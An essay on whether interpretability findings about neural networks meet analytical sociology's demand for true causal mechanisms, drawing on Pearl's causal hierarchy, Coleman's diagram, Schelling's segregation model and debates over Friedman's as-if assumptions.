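# Must an explanation of a neural network name its mechanism? The standard of analytical sociology applied to interpretability

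## Neural networks, interpretability claims and the difference between predicting and explaining

A neural network is a computer program whose behaviour comes from training rather than from written instructions. Developers choose a design, a body of data and a training procedure. The procedure adjusts the network's weights, which are millions or billions of numbers, until the outputs are good. Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) note in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* that in almost all cases the developers do not understand how the finished network gets from an input to an output.

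Interpretability researchers try to recover the mechanisms inside neural networks. They report that a layer "encodes" sentiment, or that some set of parts is "the mechanism" for a task, but the evidence for such claims varies widely. How much evidence the claims need depends on what counts as an explanation. Analytical sociologists hold that an explanation must show the real "cogs and wheels" that bring an outcome about, and that predicting the outcome accurately is not enough. Judging whether findings about neural networks meet this strict standard, or should have to, first requires knowing what the findings are about.

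### From text to the next word

A language model takes in text and returns a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) that could come next. It first splits the text into tokens and replaces each one with a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the standard design, each layer has two components. Attention moves information from one position in the text to another, and the multi-layer perceptron (MLP) processes each position separately.

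In each layer, attention and the MLP add their outputs to a running total, the residual stream. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) writes the total after layer i as rᵢ = rᵢ₋₁ + aᵢ + mᵢ, where aᵢ is the attention output and mᵢ is the MLP output. After the last layer, the model converts the total into one score per token in its vocabulary, and the scores into probabilities. The software picks a token, appends it to the text and runs the computation again.

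An activation is the list of numbers that the network computes at one point along this route. Anyone who has the model can record every activation for any input, which is far more access than a sociologist has to a town or a neuroscientist has to a brain. However, the numbers are not labelled with what they represent.

A neuron is one hidden unit of the network, and its output is a single number in an activation. Arora and colleagues found a neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an openly available model, that was automatically described as responding to the word "is" in references to state capitals. By rescaling the neuron's output, they could change the model's top answer from the capital to the state for most of 50 questions like "What is the capital of the state containing Dallas?"

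Most neurons respond to several unrelated things. The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so concepts have to share neurons. Many researchers therefore work with features instead. A feature is a direction or pattern in activations that researchers take to stand for one property of the input or of the computation. In the classic example, from word representations, the vector for "king" minus "man" plus "woman" lands close to "queen", as though one direction stood for gender. Researchers disagree about how far neurons fall short. Arora and colleagues found that about a hundred neurons were enough to control how a model matches verbs to subjects, and that neurons served as well as learned features for this purpose.

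The most common tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder, a second network trained to rewrite activations as combinations of a few features from a large learned list. *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins* (2026) describes the result as an approximate decomposition of the activation into a weighted sum of feature directions. Given the activation at the word "Dallas", a sparse autoencoder might return thousands of zeros and a handful of positive numbers, including one for a "Texas" feature and one for a "city name" feature. Training rewards accurate reconstruction of the original activation and a small number of active features, regardless of what the features mean. A person or another model labels each feature afterwards, based on the texts on which it is active.

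A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a property from a network's activations. Suppose researchers train a probe on layer 12 activations from texts that people have labelled positive or negative, and it classifies 92% of new texts correctly. This shows that layer 12 contains information about sentiment in a form that a simple classifier can extract.

An intervention changes an activation or component to see how the output changes, whereas a probe leaves the network as it is. In ablation, researchers remove a part's contribution, often by setting it to zero or to its average. In patching, they copy in an activation from a run on a different input, and in steering, they push an activation along a chosen direction or rescale it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the words "Fact: the capital of the state containing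 Dallas is", which it completes with "Austin". When they suppressed the features they had labelled "Texas" and switched on the ones they had labelled "California", the model's answer changed to "Sacramento".

A circuit is a set of network components, with the connections between them, said to carry out a task. One small circuit closes quotation marks in Python code, where a string of text must end with the same kind of quote, single or double, that opened it. OpenAI's *understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* describes the obvious method, which is to remember the opening quote and repeat it at the end. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) lays out a circuit that does this almost perfectly with 12 components and 9 connections. The network was unusual because its makers had forced most of its weights to zero to make it readable.

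Researchers usually grade a circuit by its faithfulness, or how closely it matches what the network computes on a stated test. In one common version, they switch off everything outside the circuit and measure how much of the network's performance survives. On this scale, 0 is the score with every component switched off and 1 is the score of the intact network. The Dallas study is more complicated because Lindsey and colleagues drew their diagram of the steps from a replacement model, a more readable model trained to imitate the original's internal computation. They therefore went on to make the swap in Claude itself. They estimate that the method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

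### The flagpole and the barometer

A probe that forecasts a model's behaviour almost without error may not explain that behaviour. Philosophers of science have long had reason to distrust the step from prediction to explanation. The example they cite most often is a flagpole, whose height can be calculated from the length of its shadow and the angle of the sun, although the shadow doesn't explain why the flagpole is that tall.

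Carl Hempel's account of explanation, the most influential of the mid-twentieth century, holds that to explain an event is to deduce it from true premises that include at least one law of nature. Given a flagpole's height, the angle of the sun and the fact that light travels in straight lines, one can deduce the length of the shadow, and this does seem to explain the shadow. But one can also deduce the pole's height from its shadow. If the sun stands at 45 degrees and the shadow is ten metres long, the pole must be ten metres tall. This deduction is just as valid and the prediction just as exact, but the pole is ten metres tall because someone built it that way, not because of its shadow.

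Forecasts raise the same problem. A falling barometer is a good sign that a storm is coming, but it does not cause the storm. A drop in air pressure causes both. Holding the barometer's needle in place would ruin the forecast without stopping the storm. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science concludes that explanation seems more closely tied to causes than to the ability to predict.

A prediction can also fail to explain because it is based on something irrelevant. The philosopher Wesley Salmon imagined a man who regularly takes birth control pills and does not become pregnant. No man who takes the pills becomes pregnant, so the prediction is reliable, even though the pills have nothing to do with the outcome.

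Salmon argued that explaining an outcome means citing its causes. Hempel's followers replied that this helps little until somebody says what causation is, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *20th Century Theories of Scientific Explanation* notes that much recent work looks for non-causal explanations, such as mathematical ones. Salmon's view is therefore open to challenge, but the cases themselves are harder to dispute. Almost everyone agrees that the length of a flagpole's shadow does not explain the pole's height, and a theory of explanation has to account for that.

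Explaining a neural network's ability can mean explaining how training produced it or how it works now. The latter is a question about the network's parts, what each part does, and how their arrangement produces the result. Interpretability mostly pursues this question, which even a perfectly reliable law can fail to answer. According to the gas laws, a gas expands when heated at constant pressure. Citing that law to explain why gases expand merely repeats the observation; the explanation lies in the molecules. Likewise, "This model always names the right state capital" doesn't explain how the model does it.

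### Seeing, doing and imagining

Statistics alone cannot distinguish a cause from an indicator such as a barometer. Suppose falling pressure moves the barometer's needle and also brings a storm. Now suppose, unrealistically, that the needle changes the pressure and the pressure brings the storm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that two structures of this kind imply the same pattern of correlations, so no quantity of weather records would tell them apart. We could tell them apart by moving the needle by hand and checking whether the pressure changes.

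The computer scientist Judea Pearl developed this observation into a ladder of three rungs, which the note *The Three Layer Causal Hierarchy* labels seeing, doing and imagining. The first rung, association, covers questions such as what a symptom indicates about a disease. The second, intervention, covers whether taking an aspirin will cure a headache. The third, the counterfactual, covers whether the aspirin was what stopped a particular headache. Anyone who can answer the questions on a higher rung can answer those below it, but not the reverse. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* proves that data from one rung virtually always leave the answers on higher rungs undetermined. Answering those questions requires additional assumptions about how the causes work.

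*Position* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026), a paper on what interpretability evidence can support, applies the ladder to refusal, when a chat model declines a request. A researcher might have a set of prompts, a record of whether the model refused each one, and the activations at some layer.

On the first rung, the researchers ask whether the activations predict refusal, that is, whether p(refusal | activation) differs from p(refusal). If it does, they can claim that refusal is decodable from this layer, but not that the model represents refusal there or that the layer computes it. An earlier layer might encode a different concept that affects both these activations and the later refusal, in which case the activations would predict refusal without causing it.

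To reach the second rung, the researchers have to set the activation to a value of their own choosing, let the rest of the computation run, and compare how often the model refuses with how often it did before. Pearl writes this as p(refusal | do(activation = value)), where "do" means that the value was imposed rather than observed. If the refusal rate changes, the researchers can say that intervening at this layer changes refusal under the conditions they tested. They can't call the layer *the* refusal mechanism, since other routes through the network may have the same effect, and they can't assume that the result holds for kinds of prompt they did not try.

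The third rung concerns what change to the activation would have made the model refuse one particular prompt that it answered but should have refused. A good answer supports a claim about that run only. Extending the claim to other inputs requires what Joshi and colleagues call a structural model, an account of how the variables inside the network depend on one another.

The top rung may not mean the same thing for a network as for a patient. Nobody can rerun yesterday's headache without the aspirin, but anyone with the model can rerun yesterday's prompt with one activation altered. *Large Language Models as Nondeterministic Causal Models* (2025) derives a case in which the three rungs collapse into one for language models, so that counterfactual probabilities take the same form as observed ones. The result holds when one conditions only on the root variable, which nothing else in the causal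 model influences, and the paper adds that the two kinds of probability still differ in meaning. Joshi and colleagues, by contrast, argue that the usual patching experiment performs only the middle step of a counterfactual argument, the change itself, and lacks a worked-out account of what should stay fixed while the change takes effect. A rerun does give a definite output for the altered prompt or activation, so the third rung is probably easier to reach in a network than in medicine, but that output may not show how the network normally works.

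Joshi and colleagues examined 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and judged that roughly half could be read as stronger than their evidence allowed. For example, researchers might use the verb "encodes" to describe a probing result, or the phrase "the circuit" to describe a patching result. The figure is rough because language models classified the claims, with people checking a sample, and because a verb such as "encodes" may just be a habit of the field.

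Even a claim that matches its evidence can leave out the mechanism. A researcher who shows that changing one layer changes refusal has found a cause, but has not described the steps between the request and the reply. It might be possible to predict a model's refusals with great accuracy, and to increase or reduce them at will, without knowing any of those steps. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network as the ability to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour or achieve some other practical goal. This definition ties prediction to mechanism, but a barometer predicts the weather without showing what produces it. This leaves open whether a finding that predicts what a model will do, but names no internal steps, explains anything.

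## The sociological demand for true mechanisms

Analytical sociologists study large-scale social facts, such as how segregated a city is or how fast a fashion spreads, and try to show how people's actions bring those facts about. Social scientists had long explained such facts with general laws or, much more often, with correlations. Analytical sociologists developed their standard in a dispute over this practice. They hold that such a finding does not explain the behaviour until somebody supplies the steps that produce it.

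The picture of "cogs and wheels" comes from the social theorist Jon Elster. The philosopher Petri Ylikoski reports in *Social Mechanisms* that, by Elster's 1989 definition, a mechanism explains by giving an unbroken chain of causal or intentional links from the cause to the outcome. In 1998 the sociologists Peter Hedström and Richard Swedberg edited a collection, also called *Social Mechanisms*, that turned the idea into a programme. Hedström's *Dissecting the Social* (2005) defined a social mechanism as a set of entities and activities organised so that they regularly bring about a particular type of outcome. Manzo (2011) credits these two books with setting out the movement's principles. By 2009 the field had a name and enough material for the thirty chapters of *The Oxford Handbook of Analytical Sociology*, which Hedström and Bearman (2009) introduced in *What is analytical sociology all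 about?*

### Against laws and correlations

Hempel's account, in which an explanation deduces the outcome from a law, suits sociology poorly because sociologists have hardly any laws. Ylikoski observes that most social generalisations either are truisms or hold only in a narrow domain, with untidy exceptions even there. Hedström and Ylikoski's review *Causal Mechanisms in the Social Sciences* (2010) argues that Hempel's account fails as a theory of explanation in any case.

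A reliable law can correctly predict an event without explaining it. In *Explaining Social Behavior*, Elster (2007) describes a woman with pancreatic cancer that is certain to kill her within a year. The pain becomes unbearable and she kills herself. Anyone who knew the law about the disease could have predicted that she would be dead by the end of the year, but it would be wrong to explain her death by that law, because she died by suicide.

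Correlations are easier to find than laws, and sociologists have relied on them heavily. For example, people of lower social status have poorer health. Tranow, Beckers and Becker (2016), in *Explaining and Understanding by Answering 'Why' and 'How' Questions*, treat this correlation as needing explanation, since it does not show what people of different status do, or what happens to them, that makes their health differ.

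Researchers can also account for the variation in something without explaining the thing itself. If they found that fewer people vote when the weather is bad, that might account for the difference between a turnout of 50% and one of 55%. This may be all a forecaster needs, but it would not explain why half the electorate votes at all, when a single vote almost never decides a national election. Elster compares explaining only the variation to taking the first decimal as given and explaining the second.

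Even a true statement about causes can fail to identify the mechanism. In another of Elster's cases, a man dies after eating lobster. He was allergic to lobster, but this one was also rotten, and food poisoning killed him. "He died because he ate lobster" is true, but it would also be true if the allergy had killed him, or if he had been killed by a murderer who had sworn to kill the next person he saw eating lobster.

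Elster's remedy is to open the black box by replacing one broad claim with a chain of narrower ones. He imagines, without believing it, that high unemployment reliably leads to wars of aggression. High birth rates might cause both, by creating a surplus of workers and a desire for territory. Researchers could control for birth rates, but they could never be sure they had thought of every such factor. The broad claim could instead be replaced with three narrower ones: the unemployed envy rich minorities, envious people vote for populists, and populists start wars. Any of these links could still be a mere correlation, but because each is narrower, fewer outside factors could be producing it. Together they also explain how unemployment could lead to war, which the original claim left open.

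### Coleman's diagram

Sociologists usually lay out such a chain in a diagram by James Coleman, often called Coleman's boat. Two large-scale facts, A and D, sit at the top. Below them are individuals' circumstances and states of mind, and their actions. Ylikoski illustrates it with a government that starts a job-training programme (A), after which youth unemployment falls (D).

Arrow 4 runs straight across the top from A to D and represents the claim that the programme caused the fall. Coleman thought statistics on whole societies were usually too sparse to support such a claim, so he traced a path from A down to the individuals, across to their actions, and back up to D.

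Arrow 1 points down and represents the ways the programme changes individuals' situations. Hedström and Swedberg call these situational mechanisms. The programme might teach young people a skill, introduce them to employers, or convince them that applying for jobs is worth the effort.

Arrow 2 goes from the changed situation to action. A young man who used to ignore advertisements for electricians now answers them. To explain this step, sociologists need a theory of why people act as they do.

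Arrow 3 goes back up, from what individuals do to the unemployment rate. Suppose 1,000 trainees find work. If 700 of them take jobs that other young people would have got, youth unemployment falls by only 300. If the supply of trained workers leads firms to expand, it could fall by more than 1,000. Coleman thought sociological theory was weakest at explaining this arrow. Sociologists knew a good deal about how circumstances affect people and how people then act, but they were often vague about how those actions added up.

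Specifying the steps behind each arrow can serve two purposes, which Ylikoski warns in *Micro, Macro, and Mechanisms* are often confused. The steps may be evidence that the programme caused the fall, and they also explain how it did. A large randomised trial could show that the programme works without identifying the steps, which would make them unnecessary as evidence, but Coleman's followers would still say that nobody had explained the fall.

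### Segregation that nobody asked for

The best-known illustration of arrow 3 is economist Thomas Schelling's 1971 model of segregation. Schelling used a checkerboard, but a circular road with twelve houses is enough to show the effect.

Six households of type A and six of type B alternate around the road. Each household has four neighbours, the nearest two on either side, and is content if at least two of them are of its own type. At the start every household has exactly two, so nobody wants to move. Then the households in houses 6 and 7 swap homes for an unrelated reason. This leaves the households in houses 4, 6, 7 and 9 with only one neighbour each of their own type.

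The households in houses 4 and 9 trade places, which satisfies all four. But now the households in houses 2 and 11 have too few neighbours of their own type. They trade places as well, and everybody is content.

| Step | Houses 1 to 12 (house 12 is next to house 1) | Discontented households | Average share of neighbours of the same type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | A B A B A B A B A B A B | 0 | 50% |
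| Houses 6 and 7 swap | A B A B A A B B A B A B | 4 | 42% |
| Houses 4 and 9 trade | A B A A A A B B B B A B | 2 | 58% |
| Houses 2 and 11 trade | A A A A A A B B B B B B | 0 | 75% |

The road has split into two blocks, although no household wanted more than half its neighbours to be like itself. A survey of the residents' preferences would not have revealed that this could happen. The preferences alone would not have determined the outcome either, because the order of the moves also matters. If the households in houses 6 and 7 had swapped back, the road would have returned to its mixed state.

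All three lower arrows are present here. The make-up of the neighbourhood determines whether a household is content, discontented households move, and each move changes the neighbourhood for others. Nobody could follow the moves of thousands of households by hand, so sociologists simulate them on a computer.

Such a model is a how-possibly explanation, which describes a process that could have produced an outcome without giving evidence that it did. It shows that mild preferences could segregate a town, but in any particular town, differences in income or discrimination by landlords might have produced the same map. Ylikoski notes that an outcome usually has several such explanations, and that the researcher's task is to find evidence that tells them apart.

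The same caution applies to more elaborate simulations. *Sociological individualism* (Hedström and Ylikoski 2019) describes one by Damon Centola, Robb Willer and Michael Macy, in which a handful of true believers get a whole population to enforce a norm that most people privately oppose. The doubters punish dissenters to look sincere. The simulation can show how many believers it takes to start such a cascade and how weak-willed the doubters have to be, but historians and fieldworkers have to find out whether any real group went through one.

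### Desires, beliefs and opportunities

For arrow 2, Hedström himself proposes that people act as they do because of their desires, beliefs and opportunities. A young woman applies to be an electrician because she wants steady pay, believes the firm will take her seriously, and has the certificate the job requires. If any of these had been missing, she might not have applied.

Many mechanisms in the sociological literature work by changing a person's desires, beliefs or opportunities. In the "sour grapes" mechanism, which Tranow and colleagues take from Elster, people stop wanting what they cannot have, so a lack of opportunity changes their desires. In Hedström's "rational imitation", a person sees that something has worked for others, comes to believe that it is a good strategy, and copies it.

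Even some analytical sociologists find the theory too thin. Tranow and colleagues report that Christofer Edling and Jens Rydgren complain that it leaves little room for culture and identity. Hedström does not insist on the theory. In *Rational Choice Theory As Folk Psychology*, Ylikoski and Hedström (2016) describe it as a simple version of everyday psychology that is useful for many purposes, and they recommend models with more detail about human thinking where that detail matters.

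An explanation of this kind stops at the individual. Sociologists assume that people with certain desires, beliefs and opportunities will act in certain ways, and leave psychologists and cognitive scientists to explain why. The underlying doctrine is methodological individualism. Hedström and Ylikoski slightly expand Elster's 1983 definition of it, and hold that all social phenomena can in principle be explained by individuals, their properties, their actions and their relations to one another.

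The doctrine has drawn heavy criticism. Sociologists routinely say that poor regulation caused a financial crisis, or that a failing organisation caused an accident, and it is not obvious that they must restate these claims in terms of individuals. Hedström and Ylikoski concede a good deal by rejecting "rock-bottom" explanations that start from people with no social ties, and by being willing to take norms and networks as given when nobody can yet explain them. They want explanations to cite well-understood processes at a smaller scale, which may have explanations of their own.

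Ylikoski goes further and denies that the individual has any special status. Depending on the question, the small-scale parts could be people, families or firms. Every field stops explaining at some level, and another field can study what it leaves unexplained. A chemist might explain a reaction by the properties of molecules and leave those properties for physicists to explain. On this view, sociologists stop at people because that suits their questions. Interpretability researchers would also have to choose where to stop, and no part of a network is as obvious a choice as people are in sociology.

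### What may be left out and what may not be false

According to Ylikoski, a mechanism-based explanation describes the process selectively, and a detail is relevant only if changing it would have changed the outcome. An explanation of a town's segregation can therefore leave out the residents' hair colour, and probably most of what they think about on the day they move.

In its strictest form, the demand rules out any explanation that depends on a false assumption about people's motives, thinking, information or relations, however well it predicts the outcome. Ylikoski and Hedström take a slightly milder position. They write that sociologists have to simplify human psychology but need empirical justification for whatever plays a crucial role in the explanation. They say that analytical sociology has "low tolerance for instrumentalist storytelling", meaning stories kept for their predictions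 regardless of whether they are true.

Suppose an economist correctly forecasts enrolment in a job-training programme by assuming that every young person calculates the lifetime earnings from each option and picks the highest. Interviews then show that nearly everyone enrolled because their friends did. On the sociologists' view, the economist has not explained the enrolment, because the explanation depends entirely on a calculation that never took place. Replying that the young people behaved *as if* they had done the calculation would make no difference.

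The economist Milton Friedman defended as-if assumptions of this kind. Elster says that they do not explain anything, with two exceptions. The first is where people learn by trial and error, a real process that leads them to do what a perfect calculator would have told them to do. The second is where the predictions are extraordinarily accurate, as with Newton's law of gravitation, which scientists accepted although nobody understood how bodies could act on one another at a distance. Elster thinks that rational choice theories in the social sciences seldom fall under either exception. The second exception still weakens the demand for true mechanisms, because it allows sufficiently good predictions to make up for a missing mechanism.

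### Labels for black boxes

Researchers can use the word "mechanism" without describing one. Ylikoski writes that the mechanism is then "just a label for a black box", and gives the examples of the invisible hand, cumulative advantage and democratisation. Each names a process that produces a certain kind of result. Someone who says that cumulative advantage made a scientist famous has said only that early success led to more success.

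At best, such a name covers a family of mechanisms. A scientist's early success might lead to further success because reviewers favour names they recognise, or because a first grant pays for equipment that makes the next discovery easier. Anonymous review would weaken the first mechanism but not the second. So the difference between a label and an explanation can matter in practice, and people who stop at the label may not notice that they have a choice to make. Ylikoski adds that a label can give an illusion of understanding.

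Tranow and colleagues report that many authors complain of "mechanism talk" in the social sciences, where writers appeal to mechanisms of learning, trust or reputation without saying how they work. Tranow and colleagues cite Renate Mayntz's rule that identifying a mechanism requires spelling out the process that links the starting conditions to the outcome. A short name does no harm if that process is written out somewhere.

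### Explaining without predicting

Good predictions are not enough for an explanation, and Elster came to think they are not necessary either. In *Explaining Social Behavior* he uses "causal chain" for the step-by-step account he used to call a mechanism. He now reserves "mechanism" for a familiar causal pattern that sets in under conditions nobody can state in advance, or whose net effect nobody can work out. He had already written in his 1998 essay *A plea for mechanisms* that such patterns let us explain but not predict.

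Elster's example is the child of an alcoholic. Some of these children become alcoholics and others never drink. Doing what one's parents do and doing the opposite are both common reactions. Nobody can predict how a child will react, but Elster thinks an observer can often recognise the pattern once the child has grown up. He grants that it would be better to know why one child conformed and another rebelled.

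Opposing patterns of behavior can also make a forecast accurate for the wrong reason. Some voters switch to whoever leads in the polls, and others switch to the underdog. If the two groups are the same size, their effects cancel out. The polls then predict the result well, and an analyst might conclude that the polls influence nobody, although they have changed the votes of everyone in both groups.

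*Mechanistic explanation in social contexts* (Persson 2012) points out an odd consequence of the new definition. Training makes swimmers more skilled, which lowers their risk of drowning, and more confident, which may lead them to take more risks. Suppose researchers learn enough about one group of swimmers to work out the net effect. The outcome in that group is no longer uncertain, so by Elster's definition there is no longer a mechanism. There is no law either, because the result may not hold for other swimmers. Learning more thus seems to leave the researchers able to explain less. It seems better to keep to Elster's earlier usage, in which knowing the conditions under which each step occurs improves the explanation, and to count something as a mechanism whether or not it yields predictions.

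### Evidence that the mechanism was at work

Explaining after the fact is risky because a pattern and its opposite can together account for almost any outcome. An observer can say that an alcoholic's son conformed if he drinks and rebelled if he doesn't. To claim that he rebelled, the observer needs evidence other than his sobriety.

Elster shows how to look for such evidence by asking why Broadway audiences give more standing ovations than they did twenty years earlier. He admits that the trend rests on casual impressions and newspaper reports. One possible answer is the price of tickets. People who have paid 75 dollars don't like to admit that they wasted their money, so they persuade themselves that the show was good and applaud accordingly.

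If true, this would explain the ovations, but Elster calls that a minimal test, which many other stories would also pass. He therefore asks what else ought to be true. Ovations should be less common at shows whose prices have not gone up, and at shows where firms have bought many of the tickets and given them to employees, who have no expense to justify.

Elster tests rival explanations in the same way. If ovations are now common because less sophisticated audiences come in by bus from New Jersey, they should already have been common at out-of-town performances twenty years ago. If the shows have improved, the reviews should be better and the runs longer. He advises researchers to pick the strongest rivals they can find and to make matters as hard for themselves as possible.

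### Five conditions

No single text sets out the sociological demand as a checklist, but together they support five conditions. An explanation meets the mechanism standard if:

1. It names parts that really exist in the system.
2. It says what each of those parts does.
3. It shows how the parts, given their arrangement and the order in which they act, produce the outcome. A name for the process is not enough.
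4. It assumes nothing false about whatever carries the explanation, though it may leave out details that make no difference to the outcome.
5. It has evidence in its favour beyond its fit with the outcome, including evidence against the most plausible rivals.

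## Should a false assumption that predicts well be rejected?

Economists have long objected to the ban on false assumptions. They point out that every theory simplifies, and that some theories with plainly false assumptions predict very well. Milton Friedman made the best-known case for such theories in a 1953 essay, arguing that economists should judge a theory by its predictions rather than by whether its assumptions are realistic. If he is right, a false account of how a neural network works would be acceptable as long as it predicted the network's outputs.

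### The case for as-if assumptions

In one of Friedman's examples, each leaf on a tree places itself as if it sought the most sunlight, knew the physics needed to work out the light at every spot, and could move instantly to any of them. Leaves should then be denser on the south side of a tree than on the north, and the difference should shrink or vanish where something shades the south side. Both predictions are correct. Leaves don't seek sunlight or know physics, but Friedman replied that the hypothesis is only that their density is the same as if they did.

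Similarly, an expert billiard player makes shots as if calculating the angles with complicated formulas. No player does this, but someone whose shots differed much from the formulas' answers would not be an expert. Friedman applied the same reasoning to business firms. Economists assume that firms calculate which course will be most profitable. Real managers may follow habit or guess, but firms that stray far from that course tend to go out of business, so the survivors act as if they had calculated it.

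Friedman also gave an example from physics. A body falling in a vacuum covers a distance s = ½gt² in time t, where g is the acceleration due to gravity. The formula also works for a heavy ball dropped from a roof, although the air pressure there is about 15 pounds per square inch rather than zero. That is close enough to zero for the ball but not for a feather, and Friedman thought the only way to find this out was to compare the formula's predictions with the actual fall.

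Friedman was right that nobody can judge an approximation without knowing what it is for. But the formula and the leaf hypothesis are false in different ways. The formula ignores air resistance but keeps gravity, which does pull the ball down. The leaf hypothesis replaces growth, the process that arranges the leaves, with a calculation that never happens.

### When conditions change

Friedman admitted that he did not know under what circumstances the leaf hypothesis holds. He expected the kind of tree and the soil to matter, but not whether leaves actually have the abilities the hypothesis gives them. That seems wrong, because their inability to move affects where the hypothesis fails. Suppose somebody builds a high wall along the south side of a tree in midsummer. If leaves could move instantly, they would move away from the shaded side at once. Instead, most will stay where they grew, and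 the tree will change only as new leaves replace old ones. Someone who knew that leaves cannot move from place to place could have predicted this failure, which a record of successful forecasts alone would not have revealed.

The philosopher Daniel Hausman makes the same point about computers in *Problems with Realism in Economics* (1998). He says Friedman reasoned like someone who thinks a calculating program only has to get its sums right, so there is no point in studying its algorithm. That would be fair if one could check every sum. Suppose a program stores the answers to all 10,000 sums of two whole numbers from 0 to 99, and returns 0 for anything else. A tester could try all of those sums, find no mistake and conclude that the program adds. Reading the algorithm would show that it returns 0 for 100 + 1.

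Conditions also change when people act on a forecast. For a while, economists could use the Phillips curve, which relates inflation to unemployment, to predict one from the other. The relationship stopped holding when governments tried to use it to control unemployment. Hausman concludes that prediction requires stable correlations, while control requires knowledge of causes. He thinks Friedman really wanted predictions that would permit control, and so should have wanted economists to look for causes.

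As-if models are still useful. Their users can keep to the conditions in which the models have already worked, which is enough for many forecasts. A true account of a mechanism can also fail in unfamiliar conditions if something unknown interferes, but it gives people some idea of where to expect failures. That matters most for systems that nobody can test exhaustively.

### Whether the result depends on the falsehood

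Hausman's argument shows why false assumptions are risky, but not that every false assumption ruins an explanation. In *Unrealistic Assumptions in Rational Choice Theory*, Lehtinen and Kuorikoski (2007) argue that a false assumption matters only if the result depends on it. To find out, researchers should replace the assumption with another and check whether they can still derive the result, a test Lehtinen and Kuorikoski call robustness analysis.

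Some results fail the test, such as the economist William Niskanen's explanation of the growth of government. He assumed that officials try to make their department's budget as large as possible. His result depends on this assumption, which there are good reasons to doubt. The easiest way for officials to earn more may be promotion to another department, which they might win by cutting their present budget.

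Other results pass this test. Dhananjay Gode and Shyam Sunder replaced the traders in a simulated market with programs that made random bids and offers, and the market still allocated goods efficiently. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski attribute this to the budget constraint. If a buyer cannot bid more than the goods are worth to them, and a seller cannot accept less than the goods cost, every trade benefits both sides, however foolishly they chose their prices. An economist who explained the efficiency by the traders' intelligence would therefore have picked the wrong cause, but assuming intelligent traders to simplify the algebra would have done no harm if the economist explained the efficiency by the budget constraint.

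Schelling's model of segregation supports a mixed answer. On the road with twelve houses, each household wanted at least two neighbours of its own type. If one were enough, even the four worst-placed households would still be satisfied after the chance swap, so nobody would move and the road would stay mixed. The split therefore depends on how many similar neighbours households want.

Some households might want similar neighbours because they dislike the other group, and others just because they want to live near people who speak their language. If both follow the same rule about when to move, the road will split between the groups in the same way. A researcher who got the rule right and the motive wrong would still have explained the split. In Lehtinen and Kuorikoski's terms, the researcher's assumption would be behaviourally realistic but psychologically unrealistic. The motive would matter,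 though, if the town asked whether free language lessons would keep its streets mixed.

This standard is more lenient than the strictest sociological demand, but it still demands a lot from the person who makes the assumption. People's errors are often systematic, so they may not cancel out as economists sometimes say they do, and George Akerlof and Janet Yellen showed that in some models small departures from rationality change the outcome dramatically. Lehtinen and Kuorikoski say that the burden of proof should lie with those who use blatantly unrealistic assumptions. They also concede that robustness is often hard or impossible to demonstrate, because modellers tend to make such assumptions when they could not solve the model without them.

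### Falsehoods that scientists keep on purpose

Physicists use assumptions they know to be false even when they could do without them. To explain why halving the volume of a gas at constant temperature doubles its pressure, textbooks assume that its molecules never collide with one another. The philosopher Michael Strevens argues in *Depth* (2008) that such an idealisation conveys something true, which is that collisions make no difference to this result. A model that included them would describe the gas more accurately but explain the pressure no better. On this view, the mechanism standard can allow idealisation, because the part of the account that explains the result is still true.

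Angela Potochnik's *Idealization and the Aims of Science* (2017) is harder to reconcile with the standard. Potochnik argues that scientists also idealise away influences that do make a difference, and often make little effort to remove the falsehood later, because they want to understand one causal pattern among many. Such a pattern can be worth knowing even if real cases fit it only roughly. A biologist studying how natural selection shapes a trait may assume an infinitely large population, although chance affects every real population.

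Potochnik's description of scientific practice is convincing, but it doesn't justify Friedman's assumption about leaves. The biologist ignores chance to isolate selection, which really operates. If the population were so small that chance mostly determined the outcome, the model would no longer explain the trait, however well it fit. Someone who idealises therefore has to know roughly how large the neglected influence is. Air resistance, for example, only slightly affects a falling ball but largely explains how a feather falls.

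### Opp's defence of general theories

The sociologist Karl-Dieter Opp has a different objection to mechanism explanations. He defends Hempel's view that to explain something is to derive it from a general law, and thinks that talk of mechanisms adds little. A mechanism still needs a theory to identify which factors matter. Opp (2022) argues in *The Recent Turn of Analytical Sociology* that without one, researchers can pick whichever factors their intuition suggests.

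Opp doesn't defend false assumptions, however, and illustrates the problem with an absurd argument. Its premises are that green men from Mars have told a growing number of people to stop smoking, and that humans always obey the green men. It follows that fewer people smoke, which is true. A valid argument can have false premises and a true conclusion, so a correct prediction doesn't show that the premises are true.

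In *The (Hopefully) Last Stand of the Covering Law Theory*, Ylikoski accepts that writing an explanation out as a deduction can be useful, because it forces people to state their assumptions. But he denies that the deduction is what makes it an explanation. In Hempel's scheme every premise has the same status, so nothing in the scheme separates a false premise that matters from one that doesn't. Ylikoski thinks this encourages theorists to excuse all their false premises at once. He wants explanations to rest on relationships that would hold if somebody intervened, even if only within a limited domain.

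One of Opp's examples is a study of cheating in exams, which found that students with low self-control were more likely to have been caught cheating, with a standardised coefficient of 0.32. When the researchers added other variables, including anticipated shame, moral beliefs and expected punishment, the coefficient fell to 0.008. Opp concludes that rational choice theory explains cheating better than self-control theory. But regression alone can't settle whether he is right, because the figures would look much the same if low self-control led to cheating by making students less sensitive to shame. In that case the added variables would be steps in the mechanism, and self-control would still be a cause.

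Opp has a stronger argument about beliefs and desires. He reports that Hedström, who once built his theory of action on them, now wants sociologists to avoid explanations by mental states except in the rare cases where they have reliable information about them. This applies Hedström's mechanism standard to his own theory, since a desire that nobody has observed is only an assumption. Opp replies that people in the same situation act differently depending on what they already want and believe. Government repression may lead one person to protest and another to stay home. If so, an account that mentions only the situation is incomplete, because it leaves out something that affects how people act. But unlike the story about the green men, it contains no false claim.

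### Explanations that merely make sense

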